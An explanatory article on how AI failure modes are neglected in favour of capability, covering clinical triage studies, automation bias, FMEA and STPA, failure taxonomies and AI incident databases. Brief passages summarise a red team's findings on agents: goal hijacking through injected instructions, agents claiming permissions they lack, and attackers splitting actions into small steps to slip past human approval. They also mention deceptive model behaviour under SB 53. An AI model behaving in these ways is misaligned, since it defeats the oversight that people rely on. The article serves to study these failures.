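# Failure modes treated as secondary to capability in deployed AI systems, and the harm that followed

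## What is a failure mode, and when is it treated as secondary?

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system, or people's use of it, can go wrong. The term comes from safety engineering, where teams list what might fail in a brake or a reactor pump before it is used. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also have failure modes. For example, a program that reads X-rays can overlook one kind of tumour, and a chatbot can give illegal business advice. But developers mostly publish results on capability, meaning what a system can do, usually as an average success rate on a set of test tasks. Critics charge that developers, and the hospitals, police forces and companies that deploy their products, treat failure modes as secondary to capability, and that people are harmed as a result. This charge is easy to make after any accident but hard to prove, partly because people use "AI mistakes"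 to mean several different things that need to be distinguished.

### Error, failure mode, incident, harm

Suppose an emergency department installs a triage tool, a program that sorts arriving patients by urgency. A clerk types in the patient's age, complaint and blood pressure, and the tool marks the patient "see now" or "can wait". In the vendor's tests, it was right 95% of the time. A 58-year-old woman who is having a heart attack comes in with nausea and an aching jaw, and the tool marks her "can wait".

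The wrong mark is an error, a single bad output. It comes from a failure mode, the tool's tendency to underrate heart attacks without chest pain, perhaps because its training records included few of them. That weakness was there when the hospital switched the tool on and will still be there for the next such patient. If the woman waits three hours and part of her heart muscle dies, that loss is the harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, define harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests"; organisations and the environment can also be harmed. They also count users and institutions among the sources of failure. If night clerks skip the blood-pressure box because the form is slow, that habit is a failure mode of the tool in use, even though the code works as its programmers intended.

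An incident is the whole event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm. If a nurse had noticed the woman's grey face and overruled the screen, the evening would still count as an incident in this broad sense. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) use the broad sense in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, where the public catalogue they edit admits any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, uses a narrower definition in *Name it to tame it*, which reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the same disagreement among laws. A "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act requires harm that has happened, while California's SB 53 also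 covers some deceptive behaviour by a model before anyone is harmed. The broad sense is more useful for an inquiry into neglect because a near miss is a chance to find the failure mode early.

### What the 95% leaves out

Suppose 1,000 patients come through the department in a week and 40 are true emergencies. One tool makes 50 errors, each time sending someone with a sprain to the front of the queue. A second tool also makes 50 errors, but in 30 of them it leaves an emergency patient in the waiting room. Both tools are right 95% of the time, but the second misses three out of four emergencies.

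Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this pattern in a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewed the cases it missed and found that many of those patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Four in five of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set already had a drain, so treated patients dominated the average, even though the untreated patients were the ones whose lives were at risk. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the groups on which a medical model fails often do not match the labels developers already have, so a developer who checks only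 those labels can miss those groups.

ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature OpenAI launched in January 2026, is a real but disputed example from triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 60 written cases in 16 variants each. Among cases with one correct answer, the tool chose the right level of urgency in 93% of responses to semi-urgent cases and 48% of responses to emergencies. The emergency figure is based on only four case descriptions covering two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a further check on textbook emergencies such as stroke, the tool did not underrate the urgency of any case.

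The miss rate also depends on the test format. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergency descriptions to six other models, but not to ChatGPT Health. The models underrated the urgency in 17% of responses in the original exam-style format, and in 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text. All of the free-text misses advised care the same day, which the scoring treated as too slow. Across all 60 cases, accuracy moved only from 82% to 79%. The measured miss rate on emergencies can therefore triple while average accuracy barely changes, and neither figure counts injured patients.

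*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), a later test of three chatbots on breathing problems, found a milder version of the same result. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 4.7% of all cases and 8% of high-risk ones, while Grok 4.1 underrated 13.3% and 22%. All three chatbots underrated urgency more often in high-risk cases than overall, though the high-risk group had only 50 responses per model.

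The average also can't tell us whether staff will catch the errors. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to use the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

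The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment with a harsher result. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, the first ten all correct to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated about 20% of the images correctly, down from 80%, and very experienced readers 46%, down from 82%. The AI was simulated and wrong in 12 of the 40 later cases, so the figures do not carry over to a working ward. But a better tool would not obviously lead to better checking, since a nurse who sees nineteen good marks out of twenty may have more reason to stop looking.

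Errors also differ in severity. Sending in a patient with a sprained ankle too early wastes a doctor's time, while making a patient with a heart attack wait can kill them. Even a dangerous error does not always cause harm, however. In the studies reviewed by *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), the tools underrated the urgency of between 2% and 17% of cases, but no study reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. Most of those patients may have been in no great danger or found care anyway, or the studies may have been too small to detect rare disasters. A small average error rate is consistent with either explanation. AI agents are systems built on a language model that use software tools to take actions with little or no step-by-step approval. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes their failures as similarly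 uneven, with most benign and some catastrophic.

### Capability and reliability

Most of what the average leaves out is reliability, which covers how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how severe its failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took these four aspects from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. The triage tool is consistent if it gives the same patient the same mark when the clerk enters her twice, and robust if the mark stays the same when the clerk types "stomach ache" instead of "belly pain". It is predictable if it flags the cases it is likely to get wrong. The severity of its failures depends on whether a wrong mark makes a patient wait an extra hour or leads to her death.

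A system can be more or less reliable than its capability would suggest. A rule that sends in every patient with very low blood pressure has almost no capability, but it is completely predictable within its narrow job. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested leading language models on questions that most people find easy. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each.

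### The functionality assumption

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use the term "functionality assumption" for the unstated belief that a deployed AI system works as described. A hospital makes this assumption when it reads "95% accurate" and asks nothing further. Promoters have every reason to encourage the assumption, but Raji and colleagues argue that critics share it. They borrow the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a product's advertised powers in order to warn against them. One of their examples is hiring software, where auditors check whether it selects enough candidates from protected groups but rarely ask whether its scores predict anything about the job. In the invented hospital, the vendor praises the tool's speed and the nurses' union warns that it will replace nurses, which is a worry only if the tool can do a nurse's work. Neither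 has any reason to check how the tool handles heart attacks without chest pain.

The assumption is not universal. Raji and colleagues make an exception for the US Food and Drug Administration, whose guidelines for AI in medical software put heavy weight on performance. They were writing in 2022, and AI systems have become far more capable since. The results of Kelly and colleagues count against a newer version of the assumption, encouraged by that progress, that a system which can win gold at a world programming final must also manage the easy cases.

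### Four forms of neglect

To say that someone treated a failure mode as secondary can mean any of four things, each of which could have happened in the invented hospital:

- Someone knew of the failure and released the system anyway. The vendor's testers report the missed heart attacks in March, and the tool goes live in April unchanged.
- Nobody tested for the failure. The vendor measures accuracy over all patients and never looks at heart attacks by symptom.
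- A safeguard was missing, or someone switched it off. The tool can pass doubtful cases to a nurse, and the hospital disables the option because it slows the queue.
- Nobody monitored the system in use. Patients with a "can wait" mark collapse at home all winter, and no one compares the marks with what became of the patients.

These categories describe what people did or failed to do, whereas Raji and colleagues classify failures mainly by the stage at which they enter a system. One case can fit several categories of neglect.

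### Judging a documented case

A charge of neglect is justified only if the failure was known or knowable beforehand, someone put performance, cost or launch date ahead of addressing it, and it contributed to the harm.

"Knowable" is hard to judge because every failure looks knowable after an accident. Raji and colleagues concede that no amount of testing can guarantee software without bugs and that no model handles every rare case; they object to failures so basic that the product should never have shipped. Sidhu and colleagues likewise accept that use in the world can bring out failures that checks before release cannot anticipate. A fair standard is whether a check already common in the field would have found the problem. Such a check would have found the triage tool's problem, because doctors have long known that some heart attacks come without chest pain, and the hospital could have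 run the tool on its own past patients.

The second test is whether someone had a choice. For example, the hospital's manager might learn that a fix would take two months and keep the opening date anyway, or sign a budget with no money for monitoring. Such a decision is not always wrong. Every system is released with some known faults, and if the tool finds more heart attacks than tired nurses did before it, delay also harms patients. The decision becomes neglect when nobody considers the harm to patients the tool will miss, or when the manager knows it will miss some and does not warn the nurses.

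A failure can contribute to harm without being the only cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors, and cognitive errors, and traces the errors back to the system and its context. In the emergency department, the tool's weakness, a crowded waiting room, and a nurse's misplaced trust might all have contributed. But if every bed was full and the woman would have waited three hours whatever the screen showed, the tool's error did not contribute to the harm to her heart.

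Harm from a failure does not by itself prove neglect. A second hospital might test its tool symptom by symptom, tell the nurses what it tends to miss, leave the referral option on and check outcomes every month. A patient with a combination of symptoms that no one had recorded before could still be rated "can wait" and die. The failure would have contributed to the death, even though the hospital had not treated it as secondary. Conversely, a hospital that ignored its testers' warning may go a year without an injury, through luck or because its nurses were watchful.

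The answers to the three questions are only as reliable as their sources, which fall into four grades. An official or court finding is the strongest, since investigators or judges have examined the evidence and can often compel people to hand it over. A company's admission is credible because it goes against the company's interests, though the company chooses the wording. A published measurement establishes how often an error occurs under stated conditions, and the dispute over ChatGPT Health shows how much those conditions matter. An allegation, such as the complaint that opens a lawsuit, may be true, but no one has tested it yet. Each claim in a case gets its own grade. For example, a court may have found that a delay killed the patient, while the claim that managers knew of the fault still rests on the family's complaint.

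People who catalogue incidents work under similar uncertainty. Paeth and colleagues describe a scheme in which analysts label a technical cause "known" or "potential", because public reports are usually incomplete. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) ranks estimates of harm from direct measurement down to abstention, which is for cases where the evidence does not support even a rough number. It also warns against treating missing data as an absence of harm. That warning applies especially to the fourth form of neglect, because a hospital that never follows up the patients its tool assigned to wait will have no harm on record, even if some were harmed.

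## How do engineers and researchers catalogue failure modes?

Whether a failure could have been foreseen depends partly on how people look for failures. Safety engineers look before release, while AI researchers have mostly collected past failures and sorted them into types.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists and ranks what could go wrong with each part of a product or step of a process. Engineers have applied it to the space shuttle and US nuclear power plants (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022).

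Suppose a hospital plans to install an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. The alert program reads pulse, temperature and blood tests from the patient's record, estimates the risk of sepsis, and pages a nurse when the risk passes a threshold. An FMEA team, ideally with nurses and doctors as well as programmers, starts by listing everything the alert has to do, including what happens after the program estimates the risk. The review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* found that studies deal inconsistently with who receives an alert, what threshold triggers a response and whether staff can manage the number of alerts.

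For each function, the team works out how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what it would do to the patient, and how anyone would notice. The team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence, and difficulty of detection. A 10 means the failure would be catastrophic, would happen very frequently, or would almost never be noticed by staff in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and works on the failure modes with the highest numbers first. The scores in this table are invented.

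| Function | Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate risk | Program rates a patient with sepsis as low risk | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Get the patient treated | Nurse ignores a true alert after many false ones | 9 | 4 | 5 | 180 |
| Collect data | Blood test reaches the program hours late | 7 | 5 | 5 | 175 |
| Page a nurse | Alerts repeat for a patient already on antibiotics | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
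| Page a nurse | Server crash stops all alerts | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

The team would start with the septic patients whom the program rates as low risk. If nurses keep doing their own sepsis checks alongside the alert, they will catch more of these misses, so the team might lower the detection score from 8 to 4. That would halve the risk priority number from 216 to 108.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, worked through a similar example with software that finds tumours on scans. They scored a hardware fault 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, because it is rare and easy to notice. An unreliable model scored 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest in their example, because a missed tumour might go unnoticed until the treatment decision. They chose these scores assuming that the clinic knows nothing about how the model performs on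 unusual input. Mercolli and colleagues argue that vendors, who do know something about this, should share their test results so that the clinic doesn't have to assume the worst.

A hospital can also list the right failure and still badly underestimate its risk. Mercolli and colleagues score any failure that happens more than 5% of the time as a 10 for occurrence. When outside researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed alert, it caught only 33% of sepsis cases, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. A team that counts misses per septic patient would have to raise the occurrence score in the top row from 3 to 10, and the risk priority number from 216 to 720.

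A more basic flaw is that the ranking can put a nuisance ahead of a failure that could kill someone. In the table, a server crash that silences every alert scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while repeated alerts about a patient already on antibiotics score 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the team would deal with the repeated alerts first. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) traces the problem to the scales, which put failures in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three such scores has no clear meaning. The paper also shows how erratic the results can be. Failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both come to 192, but one more point of severity raises the first to 256 and the second only to 216. A sensible team would review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever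 the product.

Even if the team ranks the failures poorly, the list is useful later as a record of what the team had thought of. If a server crash is on the list and a patient dies during one, the hospital can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Unsafe interactions without a broken part

A system can also cause harm when every part of it works. Engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for such cases. They map who or what controls each step, then look for instructions that would be dangerous in some situation.

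For the sepsis alert, the analysts would begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death. Next they would draw the control structure. A hospital committee sets the alert threshold, the program pages a nurse, the nurse calls a doctor, and information about the results should flow back to the committee. For each control action, the analysts would consider what happens if it is missing, wrong or badly timed. A page sent during a shift change, for instance, may reach nobody. Finally they would work out what could lead to each unsafe action, including missing feedback.

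Suppose the committee sets a low threshold so that the program misses few patients. The program pages each nurse forty times a shift, nearly always with a false alarm, and the nurses start muting it. The committee's monthly report includes the number of alerts sent but not the number muted. When another septic patient goes untreated, the committee concludes that the threshold is still too high and lowers it again. The server, the program and the pagers all work as designed. An FMEA team could list "nurse ignores a true alert", as in the table, but might not see that the committee makes the problem worse by lowering the threshold.

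In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on text-to-image programs, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who build, evaluate or manage such programs. Then they applied each method to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters in a product, and using the product to plan a film. The lead author spent about 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. The three FMEAs produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes, and the three STPAs produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. The analyses did not require detailed knowledge of the model itself.

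Many of the results were familiar, such as filters that let pornography through. A less familiar one was that the filter for removing non-English text from the training data could also remove new English words. These words often come from marginalised groups, and artists from those groups might then find that the program does not understand them. Both methods revealed this problem. STPA also revealed coordination problems between teams. For example, the staff responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements too late, or the product team might never see what the image filter had blocked.

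This is good evidence that the methods produce plausible lists of failures, but it does little to show that the lists are right. Rismani and colleagues had to assume parts of the company structure they analysed, none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they could not check whether the predicted failures occur. They also found it hard to apply either method to the inside of the model, which does not divide cleanly into parts with separate functions.

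Practitioners had raised the same difficulty in interviews for a 2022 paper by Rismani and colleagues, who spoke to 30 people whose work at six companies involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most liked having an ordered set of steps but doubted that the steps would work for a system with no defined use. A team can list in an afternoon what a sepsis alert has to do, but it can't write such a list for a general-purpose chatbot. One product manager said both methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions, mostly from hour-long interviews, so they are better evidence of attitudes than of how the methods would perform.

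Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the companies building the most advanced models do not describe any structured hazard analysis in detail. One obstacle is that STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) takes a lot of tedious expert work. Engineers now hand much of that work to language models, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards in it too, such as a report being emailed before its errors are resolved.

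### Catalogues of past failures

Researchers who collect past failures do not have to guess what might happen, but they depend on what outsiders can learn about a case. Raji and colleagues started with more than 800 entries in a public repository of AI controversies. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had described the technology as AI or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm. They then tagged each case with what had gone wrong, and merged and regrouped the tags over several meetings. The result has four groups:

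- Impossible tasks are jobs that no AI system could do. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face, although appearance gives no sound basis for such a judgement.
- Engineering failures come from design, implementation or missing safety features. Nest Labs sold a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that users could silence with a wave of the hand, and the company later found that other movements could switch it off by accident.
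- Post-deployment failures appear when a system meets conditions its makers had not prepared for. Google's search engine answered a query about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do.
- Communication failures are false or misleading claims about a product. The start-up ScaleFactor advertised AI that would replace accountants, while human accountants did most of the work.

Unlike FMEA, in which the team takes the product's purpose as given, this taxonomy includes a group for impossible tasks. Raji and colleagues place the Epic Sepsis Model among the engineering failures, because its testing before release may have been insufficient. An FMEA table would list the effect on the ward, a patient whom the program rates as low risk, rather than the developer's earlier mistake.

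Li and colleagues adapted this taxonomy to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, and tested it on 499 reported incidents. They divided implementation failures into finer types, such as hallucination. They also added failure modes for what users do, because Raji and colleagues had concentrated on engineering and many of the newer incidents involved people misusing a working system. Their 14 failure modes follow the life of a product:

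| Stage | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Design | Problematic data collection and use, for example without consent; poor training data; heavy demand for energy, money or labour |
| Development and evaluation | Hallucination, or presenting falsehoods as fact; lack of common sense; failed safety guardrails; output that breaks the norms of the situation, such as gibberish; weak resistance to prompts meant to cause misbehaviour |
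| Release | Unclear information about what the system can and cannot do; a plausible use that the developer did not anticipate |
| Use | Undisclosed or unwelcome use; disputed use, where nobody can tell whether AI was involved; improper use, such as a professional failing to check the output; malicious use |

Two of the researchers practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and resolved every disagreement through discussion. This produced one label per incident, but it doesn't measure how often two people who hadn't practised together would choose the same label. Li and colleagues note that, unlike an FMEA team, they studied failures after they happened and could not inspect a system's components.

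The AI Incident Database has a more technical scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, describe how an analyst records what the system was for, how its makers built it, and which technical faults contributed to the harm. News reports usually reveal the system's goal but rarely its software, so the analyst looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, draws on expert knowledge of similar systems, and attaches passages from the reports to support each label. According to the database's *GMF* page, the analyst marks each label "known" if it is almost certain or "potential" if it is probable.

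Annotators marked 51% of all labels for the first 41 incidents as only "potential", even though they were experienced machine-learning researchers and engineers. The goal is nearly always known, so most of that uncertainty probably concerns the methods and the faults. Analysts who draw on earlier incidents also risk letting a wrong guess about one translation program influence their analysis of the next. But they mark their guesses as guesses, and a reader can check the passages behind them.

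### Catalogues for AI agents

Catalogues of AI failures need additional entries for agents, because agents act as well as answer. Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. The team had run a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on existing agent systems and ones it expected to appear. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents the taxonomy as a continuation of a 2019 list for traditional AI. *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), a news article, counts at least ten new classes of failure in the taxonomy, such as an attacker's program posing as a legitimate agent.

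Much of that first version was a forecast, based on interviews, early experience and exercises in which staff imagined possible attacks. The red team then checked it against a year of attacks on deployed agent systems. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that some predictions were right, others were wrong, and some failures were ones nobody had anticipated. The team added seven categories. One is goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal. In another, an agent claims permissions it does not have, and a second agent does not check the claim.

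Bypassing human approval was the failure the red team exploited most consistently. A person who has to approve a long series of requests may stop reading them, much as the nurses in the sepsis example stop answering their pagers. Attackers can also split a dangerous action into small steps that each look harmless. Microsoft reports how common these weaknesses are only in phrases such as "very high frequency", so readers can't calculate a rate. Most of the seven additions involve an attacker, which is natural for a red team but leaves out failures caused by ordinary incompetence.

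Agents often fail through ordinary incompetence when several share a job, for example when one writes a program and another tests it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that a group can fail in ways its members would not alone, because each agent sees only part of the task. Cemri and colleagues (2025) built the best-known catalogue of these failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They analysed more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven popular systems, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

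MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises them as faults in specification and system design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop; misalignment between agents, as when one fails to pass on what it has learned; and faults in checking and finishing the work, as when an agent ends a task too early. Cemri and colleagues measured how well human annotators agreed on the labels and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

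kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people would agree half the time by guessing but agree 94% of the time, kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88. Perfect agreement gives 1, and guessing gives 0. A score of 0.88 is high, so annotators can apply the definitions consistently. They may still agree on the wrong cause, since a transcript shows what the agents wrote and did but not why.

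MAST is also of limited help before release. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a designer planning a new system can't tell from the taxonomy which of the 14 failures that system is most likely to have. A newer catalogue, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), focuses on communication and aims to help developers detect failures early. The researchers allow several labels per failure because causes interact, and they found that the broad categories settled quickly as they added cases. However, they used language models for part of the construction and evaluation, and they say others still need to validate the taxonomy on deployed agents. They also warn that a company could use it to add superficial monitoring and make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

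### One arrest under two schemes

The choice of catalogue affects who appears to be at fault. In one incident that Pittaras and McGregor use to demonstrate GMF, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated the phrase into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

A GMF analyst first records the system's goal, which is translation, and then looks in the database for similar incidents, such as gender bias in Google Translate and a Chinese app that produced a racial slur. Because Facebook had announced a switch to neural networks, the analyst records them as the method. Experts know that translation programs struggle with Arabic because it has so many dialects. The analyst therefore lists two causes, limited training data and distributional bias (a skew in the training data). Both causes lie in the model and its data, and the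 obvious remedy is to train it on more Arabic.

In Li and colleagues' scheme, the mistranslation could count as a hallucination, since the software presented a false meaning as fact. But the arrest also fits their definition of improper use, in which someone relies on AI for work that requires professional training and fails to review the result. Translating evidence for an arrest requires such training, and an officer who could read Arabic would have seen the mistake at once. Li and colleagues applied both labels to lawyers and others who presented invented material in court, because the harm required both the false output and a person who did not check it. Classifying the Facebook case as improper use means that the police share the blame and that the remedy is to have a translator read the post before anyone makes an arrest.

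Raji and colleagues discuss police in Las Vegas who ran unsuitable photographs through a face recognition system. They classify this as an unanticipated interaction, a type of post-deployment failure, and argue that designers can prevent such misuse with instructions, warnings or error messages. By the same reasoning, Facebook, which deployed the software, would share responsibility if it displayed the translation without warning that it might be wrong.

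All of these classifications are defensible, since the arrest required both a bad translation and police who trusted it. But a company can blame its customers by choosing a scheme with a category for improper use, and a police force that wants to blame the software can choose one that lists only technical causes. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, observe that taxonomies of harm tend to reflect "the goals and biases of their creators", as do taxonomies of failure. Their own taxonomy classifies the harms people suffer, so it can record the man's loss of liberty before anyone decides who was at fault, but it is less useful to an engineer deciding what to fix.

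### What the methods miss

Shebl and colleagues checked how well hospital staff foresee failures. In 2009, two teams in England each ran a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful dosing. The researchers compared the results with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

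The sample is small, and staff do not report every mistake, but the result suggests that experts can describe a process in detail and still overlook something mundane. A search of the hospital's own incident reports would have found the omitted doses, which is why Shebl and colleagues advise teams not to rely on personal experience alone. A developer of a sepsis alert could likewise compare an FMEA with the catalogues of past failures, but those are also incomplete because they contain only what somebody noticed and made public.

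A team can also do a good FMEA or STPA on a product that should not exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. The analysis might make it slightly safer, but it would not settle whether anyone should automate that judgement. A team analysing software meant to detect criminality from faces could list poor lighting and camera faults without concluding that the task is impossible.

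Lists of failure modes also go out of date. A new model version can fundamentally change how a group of agents behaves, so *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* calls for re-testing after every update. If a hospital completes its FMEA in March and the vendor replaces the model in June, some of the scores may not apply to the new model.

Labels such as "hallucination" and "limited training data" describe a fault without recording who knew about it, which is the most serious gap for a charge of neglect. The same label can apply to a flaw the developer measured before launch and to one nobody had seen. To tell these apart, an investigator needs dated evidence from inside the organisation, such as test reports, emails or the FMEA itself.

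## What do incident records show, and what do they miss?

The arrest over a mistranslated Facebook post is one entry in the AI Incident Database. Researchers have used this database and similar ones to count which failures hurt people most often. The charge that developers neglected failure modes would look strong if most reported harm came from errors they could have tested for, but it would need revising if most came from criminals using tools that worked as intended. However, the records contain only what someone noticed and published, and the totals depend heavily on how each database is compiled.

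### Four records and their counts

Members of the public and specialists submit news stories and other reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which reports describe the same incident. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, counted 1,597 incidents in a copy of the database from 27 July 2026. By late September, the newest entry on the database's front page was number 1,697, although entry numbers are not an exact count of incidents.

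People also review the entries in the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. According to Li and colleagues, the repository defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is largely automated. It scans mainstream media worldwide every day, according to an OECD (2026) conference talk, and groups articles about the same event. AI then writes a summary and explains why the event counts as an incident or a hazard. The monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards on 3 December 2026, up about 630 from the OECD's count of about 18,935 some three weeks earlier. The editors of the AI Incident Database would need more than a year to add 630 incidents at their pace from February to July 2026.

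The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database. It uses language models to classify each incident from the database's reports in several ways, including by the 13 types of harm in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, each rated from negligible to catastrophic.

| Record | Who finds the cases | Who classifies them | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' searches | Human editors | 1,597 incidents (July 2026) |
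| AIAAIC repository | Manual submissions | Human reviewers | 2,872 incidents since 2016, combined with the AI Incident Database (September 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | AI | About 19,565 incidents and hazards (December 2026) |
| MIT tracker | None; it uses the AI Incident Database | Language models | No separate collection |

The combined figure in the table comes from *Whose Risks Count?*, in which Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the first three records. From the OECD monitor, they kept only entries in which AI had contributed to actual harm. After they removed duplicates, 9,001 incidents remained between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor.

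Hazards account for much of the gap between 9,001 and the OECD's own total. Of nine entries that the monitor dated 2 December 2026, six were hazards, and five of those were warnings. In one, the Greek prime minister told students about the danger of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), and in another, Elon Musk said that AI might wipe out humanity. Policymakers may want to track such warnings, but nobody was hurt in them.

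Language models save a great deal of labour in classifying incidents and may be about as reliable as people, though that is not a high standard. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Several models agreed more closely with the experts' final consensus ratings than the experts had agreed with each other. One model reached the human standard on all five classifications, but only after the researchers had rewritten its instructions using the same ten incidents. Readers can trust the tracker to distinguish very different harms, such as a death and an insult, but not to detect a small change in average severity.

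### What the main studies counted

Li and colleagues took their 499 generative-AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and left out the OECD monitor because software selects its entries. Each incident was labeled with every failure mode that applied.

Of the failures recorded, 301 were in the way people used a system, 118 in development and evaluation, 112 in design and 9 in release. Malicious use accounted for 198, or about 40% of the incidents, and included impersonation, fraud, political fakes and pornographic images of people who had not consented. Another 80 involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as replacing a human artist's work with generated pictures, and 23 involved improper use. Hallucination accounted for 56.

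Most of the people harmed had not used the system. They were people whose faces or voices someone had copied, magazine editors swamped by generated submissions, or the general public. Among users, hallucination was the failure most often linked to harm. Hallucination was common in systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common failure in those that produce images, audio or video.

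Li and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study by Velázquez and colleagues, who used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. They found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person using the system, and that malicious use was much less prominent. The difference in technology probably explains part of this, because a bad translation misleads the person who asked for it, while a fake video can humiliate someone who has never used the program. The two teams also used different coding methods, so the comparison is only rough.

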